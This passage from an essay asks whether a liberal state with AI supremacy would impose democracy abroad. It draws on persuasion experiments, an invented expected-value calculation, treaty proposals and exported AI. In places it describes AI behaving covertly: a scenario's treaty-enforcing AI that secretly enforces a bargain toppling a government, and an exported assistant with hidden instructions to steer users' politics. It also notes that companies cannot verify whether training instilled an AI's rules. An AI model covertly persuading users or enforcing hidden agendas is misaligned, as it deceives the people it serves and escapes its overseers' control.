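Local resistance is harder to predict. If AI replaced a ruler's soldiers and officials, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a leader installed by foreigners would need fewer local supporters. Machines could also patrol a country for decades, so rebels could not just wait for the occupier to leave. But in Ukraine, cheap drones have also helped a weaker army destroy expensive equipment, and no state has yet tried to occupy a country mainly with machines, let alone make it a democracy that way.

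Poor local knowledge is the only check on intervention whose removal might make intervention less common. AI can already translate and summarise far more foreign news than any embassy staff could read. Before the invasion of Iraq, an honest forecast based on the conditions that Downes and Monten later identified would have given democracy there a poor chance. But MacAskill and Moorhouse note that officials often choose loyal advisers over impartial experts, and that an AI adviser could confirm what its user already believes.

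Domestic opposition would probably weaken as wars became cheaper and safer for the holder's citizens. American voters gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress in 2006, when the Iraq war was going badly and killing Americans every week. The 2024 paper on autonomous weapons adds that with fewer people on the battlefield, journalists and legislators would find it harder to learn what had happened. Voters sometimes care about foreigners' suffering even when it doesn't affect them, but this can lead them to demand interference, as in 1986, when Congress overrode Ronald Reagan's veto to impose sanctions on South Africa.

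Allies could do little to stop a state that no longer needed their bases or soldiers. They had limited influence even in 2003, when Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory and the United States attacked from Kuwait instead. Allies have more influence while a country is still building its lead, because the most advanced chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Once it has that lead, they might need protection themselves. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* warns that concentrated control of the AI supply chain threatens other countries' sovereignty, especially the European Union's. Ikenberry's case for strategic restraint would not help them much, since it gives a reason to hold back only to a leader that expects to decline.

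### Influence without force

A state that could persuade enough people abroad might not need to overthrow other regimes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that a country could gain a decisive advantage through persuasion, without physical or cyber attacks.

The best evidence on how well current AI persuades people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a position on British policy, exchanged text messages with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated the position again. The conversations typically lasted about fourteen minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they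 had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion, in points, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

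The humans had good reason to try hard. Most groups could earn bonuses of up to £1,000, and the debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and were paid to research them. In their coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart, so a government could lie without losing much persuasive power.

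In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence per person compared with the control group, and the AI increased them by about 21 pence.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 people from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

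These experiments make cheap foreign influence campaigns more plausible, but they do not show that a liberal state could persuade a country to abandon its political system. The participants were paid volunteers who discussed ordinary policy questions. A dictatorship can block foreign services and punish people who use them, and joining a protest against it takes much more commitment than giving away part of a pound. But a single conversation is a weak test of the influence of an assistant that someone consults every day for years. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest testing whether repeated conversations preserve or strengthen the effect.

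### An invented calculation

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how weaker checks could change a government's decision. Suppose a liberal state values turning a certain dictatorship into a democracy at 100. It multiplies this value by the chance of success and subtracts the cost.

| Situation | Chance of success | Expected value | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI supremacy | 0.2 | 20 | 60 | -40 |
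| Success likelier, cost unchanged | 0.7 | 70 | 60 | +10 |
| Cost lower, success no likelier | 0.2 | 20 | 10 | +10 |
| Both changes | 0.7 | 70 | 10 | +60 |

Before AI supremacy, the state holds back. Either change alone makes intervention look worthwhile. If both happen, the state gives up a gain of 60 by leaving the dictatorship alone, so it will hold back only if it gives self-determination a separate weight of more than 60.

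In the first row, a state that gives self-determination no weight and one that gives it a weight of 80 make the same choice, so their behaviour does not show which is which. In the last row, only the second state holds back. American restraint towards well-armed or distant dictatorships since 1991 is therefore weak evidence of what the United States would do if intervention became easy and likely to succeed.

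The sum leaves out the harm that a failed attempt can do. If failure led to a civil war that the state valued at minus 50, the last result would fall from +60 to +45. A government that ignored foreign deaths would leave this figure out, which is one reason the calculation is only as reliable as the people making it. Kant would reject the calculation altogether, because his rule against forcible interference does not depend on its result.

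Governments may also ask AI systems to assess possible wars. *The Prompt War* (2025) reports a test in which an AI's judgements about military intervention depended mostly on the probability of victory and on domestic support, and less on military, economic and humanitarian costs. If later systems judged wars in the same way, the better odds that AI supremacy brings would strongly increase their support for intervention. A government could instruct its system to give self-determination more weight, but only a government that already cared about self-determination would do so.

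### Why a secure state might hold back

Supremacy could also reduce what a state would gain from changing other regimes. Mearsheimer expects a state to crusade when it is safe, but Owen found that states impose institutions most often when they feel insecure. Suppose half the value of 100 in the invented sum came from the safety a new democracy would bring. A state that nobody could threaten would not need that safety, so its result after both changes would fall from +60 to +25.

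However, a state with AI supremacy might still fear losing it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how a state could use its advantage to stop every other AI programme by threats or force. It could do this while leaving dictatorships in power, as long as it could inspect their data centres. But if it trusted democracies but not dictatorships to build advanced AI, it would have a security reason to care how other countries were governed.

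A state with far better medicines, energy and software could also get much of what it wants by sharing them. *Hawkish nationalism vs international AI power*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, denies that very advanced AI must make the country that develops it an untouchable hegemon. It argues that sharing the benefits, and even some of the power over the AI, could build partnerships that leave every side better off.

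If such an offer had a 0.6 chance of bringing about democracy at a cost of 5, its result in the invented calculation would be +55, only 5 less than for force. Even a weak commitment to self-determination would then rule out force. The offer would still count as interference by Rawls's standard, since he thought liberal governments should not pay other peoples to become more liberal.

MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence that countries become more likely to adopt democratic institutions as they get richer, so a patient liberal state might share its wealth and wait. But AI could break this link by helping a rich dictatorship monitor its whole population. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes a similar point about China, whose government sees AI as a way to strengthen the state and manage social stability. A liberal state that shared its technology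 and saw no reform might lose patience.

A liberal state might also believe that it should leave other peoples alone. Some liberal constitutions limit the use of force. Japan's renounces war, and Germany's prohibits preparations for a war of aggression. However, both countries adopted these limits after a crushing defeat and under foreign occupation, and neither has since had the power to remake other countries at will. The closest American equivalent is the presumption of non-intervention that the White House announced in 2025, which did not prevent two attacks on foreign governments in the following months.

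### Who would hold the lead?

The holder of AI supremacy could be a company instead of an elected government. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* reports that Washington spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while US private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. A company has customers and shareholders instead of voters, so it might be willing to sell to dictators. It could also make foreign policy without consulting anyone. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Sevastopol, in Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet. He later said that agreeing would have made his company complicit in an act of war.

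A government could take control of such a company, and probably would if it believed the company's AI was about to outmatch its army. This would put elected leaders in charge, but it would also give them power that their opponents at home could not match. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* warns that any group controlling such AI could ignore political checks and balances.

In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, an oversight committee controls the most advanced AI during the 2028 American election. Its members include the president and several of his allies but few supporters of the opposition candidate. The election is fair because enough members vote to keep it fair. When voters ask who controls the AI, the vice president, who is the government's candidate, describes the committee without giving details. *AI 2027* presents this as a good outcome, although the election's fairness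 depends on people the public did not choose for that task.

The tools that help a state influence foreigners would also work on its own citizens. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies supplying persuasive AI could decide which positions it will argue for. Kokotajlo similarly worries that a slight bias in popular chatbots could swing an election undetected, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

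A faction that captured the state might care less than a liberal government about how other countries were ruled. But it would have just overridden its own citizens' rights, so it would be unlikely to respect the rights of foreigners. Even dictatorships therefore have an interest in who controls AI in the leading country.

### Promises made in advance

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the best time to promise non-interference is before anyone has superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The United States and China could agree now that whichever gained it would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of getting all of them. The expected share is the same in both cases, but the first gains matter more than later ones, and losing everything would be a disaster.

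This resembles Rawls's thought experiment, in which negotiators do not know how strong their own countries are. Real governments have some idea of their relative strength. The United States has far more computing power than China, so it has less reason than China does to sign an agreement that treats them as equally likely to win.

Enforcing the promise afterwards would be as hard as enforcing Aschenbrenner's deal. As MacAskill and Moorhouse say, the winner would no longer have an incentive to share power, and only its own courts, legislators and voters could hold it to its word. In 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders when it gave up the nuclear weapons left on its territory. Russia broke the promise in 2014. Ukraine and its partners could at least respond with sanctions and weapons, a remedy that victims of a state with AI supremacy would not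 have. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists credible guarantees of non-aggression and benefit-sharing among its open questions.

Promises to share benefits are easier to enforce when the benefits are hard to take back. Once a country has learned to make a new medicine, the state that invented it cannot easily take that knowledge back. But the owners of an AI system running on American computers can cut off another country's access overnight. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give countries something they can keep. The Centre for Future Generations says these models prevent power from concentrating, but that countries need strong defences against their misuse.

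Another approach is to prevent any state from gaining supremacy. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, recommends this. In Alexander's summary, the United States and China trace about 98.5 percent of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both countries can inspect. They then raise the permitted level of AI at the same pace. A country that hid the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead with it.

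Under this agreement, the United States and China police each other, since either can resume its own race if it catches the other cheating. This gives China's government real protection against American interference. It protects smaller countries much less. They take part as observers with almost no vote, and receive data centres, AI services and a share of the wealth in exchange for following the rules. During the Cold War, having two superpowers did not save Hungary from Soviet tanks or Guatemala from an American-backed coup.

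*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes giving more states a part in enforcement. An international organisation would keep most of the computing power for advanced AI in a few secure places. Member states could switch off dangerous work together and, in extreme cases, intervene on their own, including against the organisation itself if it tried to seize power. The plan depends on enough members keeping the means to act after AI becomes very powerful. It would also allow intervention against a country over its AI, whatever that country's political system.

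The last idea is to build legal limits into the AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that if outsiders could verify the rules an AI follows, governments would know how another country's systems would behave and could make treaties more easily. For example, a state might train its military AI to refuse to carry out an unlawful attack on another country. The AI itself would enforce the limit unless its owner retrained or replaced it.

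*AI 2027* imagines a way to prevent this. The United States and China jointly design an AI mainly to enforce their treaty, then replace their chips with new ones that can run only that AI. A government that wanted to break the treaty would first have to defeat the AI running on most of its own computers. But in the story, the new AI actually enforces the secret bargain that brings down the Chinese government. *AI 2027* also explains in an appendix that a company can write rules for its AI but cannot currently check whether training has made the AI adopt them.

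The wording of the limits would matter too. An AI that obeyed only the American constitution could refuse to fight a war that Congress had not approved, but Congress approved the invasion of Iraq. An AI that obeyed the United Nations Charter might have refused to take part, but the Bush administration argued that earlier Security Council resolutions permitted the invasion. Someone would have had to decide whether the AI should accept that argument. If the administration itself had decided, the limit would not have restrained it much.

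### Exported AI and self-determination

A liberal state could spread its values by selling AI that reflects them. If nobody forces a country to buy or use it, the sale does not break the rule of non-intervention. But the sale may still violate the people's self-determination, because outside control does not always require force.

Suppose a student in a dictatorship asks a foreign AI about a massacre that her government denies, and gets a truthful answer. This is much like listening to a foreign radio station. The answer leaves her freer to judge her own government, so it doesn't seem to violate her people's self-determination, even if the government objects.

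Now suppose the same AI has secret instructions to steer ordinary conversations towards the benefits of elections. Every statement might be true, and users could stop at any time, but a foreign government would be using a service that people rely on for other purposes to change their political system without their knowledge. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues make this more worrying, because participants who heard many claims were often persuaded by them and could rarely spot the inaccurate ones. A campaign that would fail if people knew about it comes close to outside control.

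Completely neutral AI is not a realistic solution. When an official asks an AI to help identify anonymous critics, both helping and refusing favour a political position. Letting each government adjust the AI for its own country would respect the government's wishes more reliably than the people's. A government that consults its citizens, as Rawls's Kazanistan does, would have a better claim to make such changes than one that jails them for complaining.

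It is fairer to publish what an AI will and will not argue for, and to leave people a choice of suppliers. People have that choice today because Chinese companies offer good models that anyone can download. A state with AI supremacy might have no serious competitor, and people would then have to choose between its AI and a much worse one. If they chose the better AI and gradually became more liberal, their country would have changed without anyone coercing or deceiving them. But the change would have come largely from decisions made in a foreign country about what the AI should say, and only that country's citizens, if anyone, would have had a vote on those decisions.
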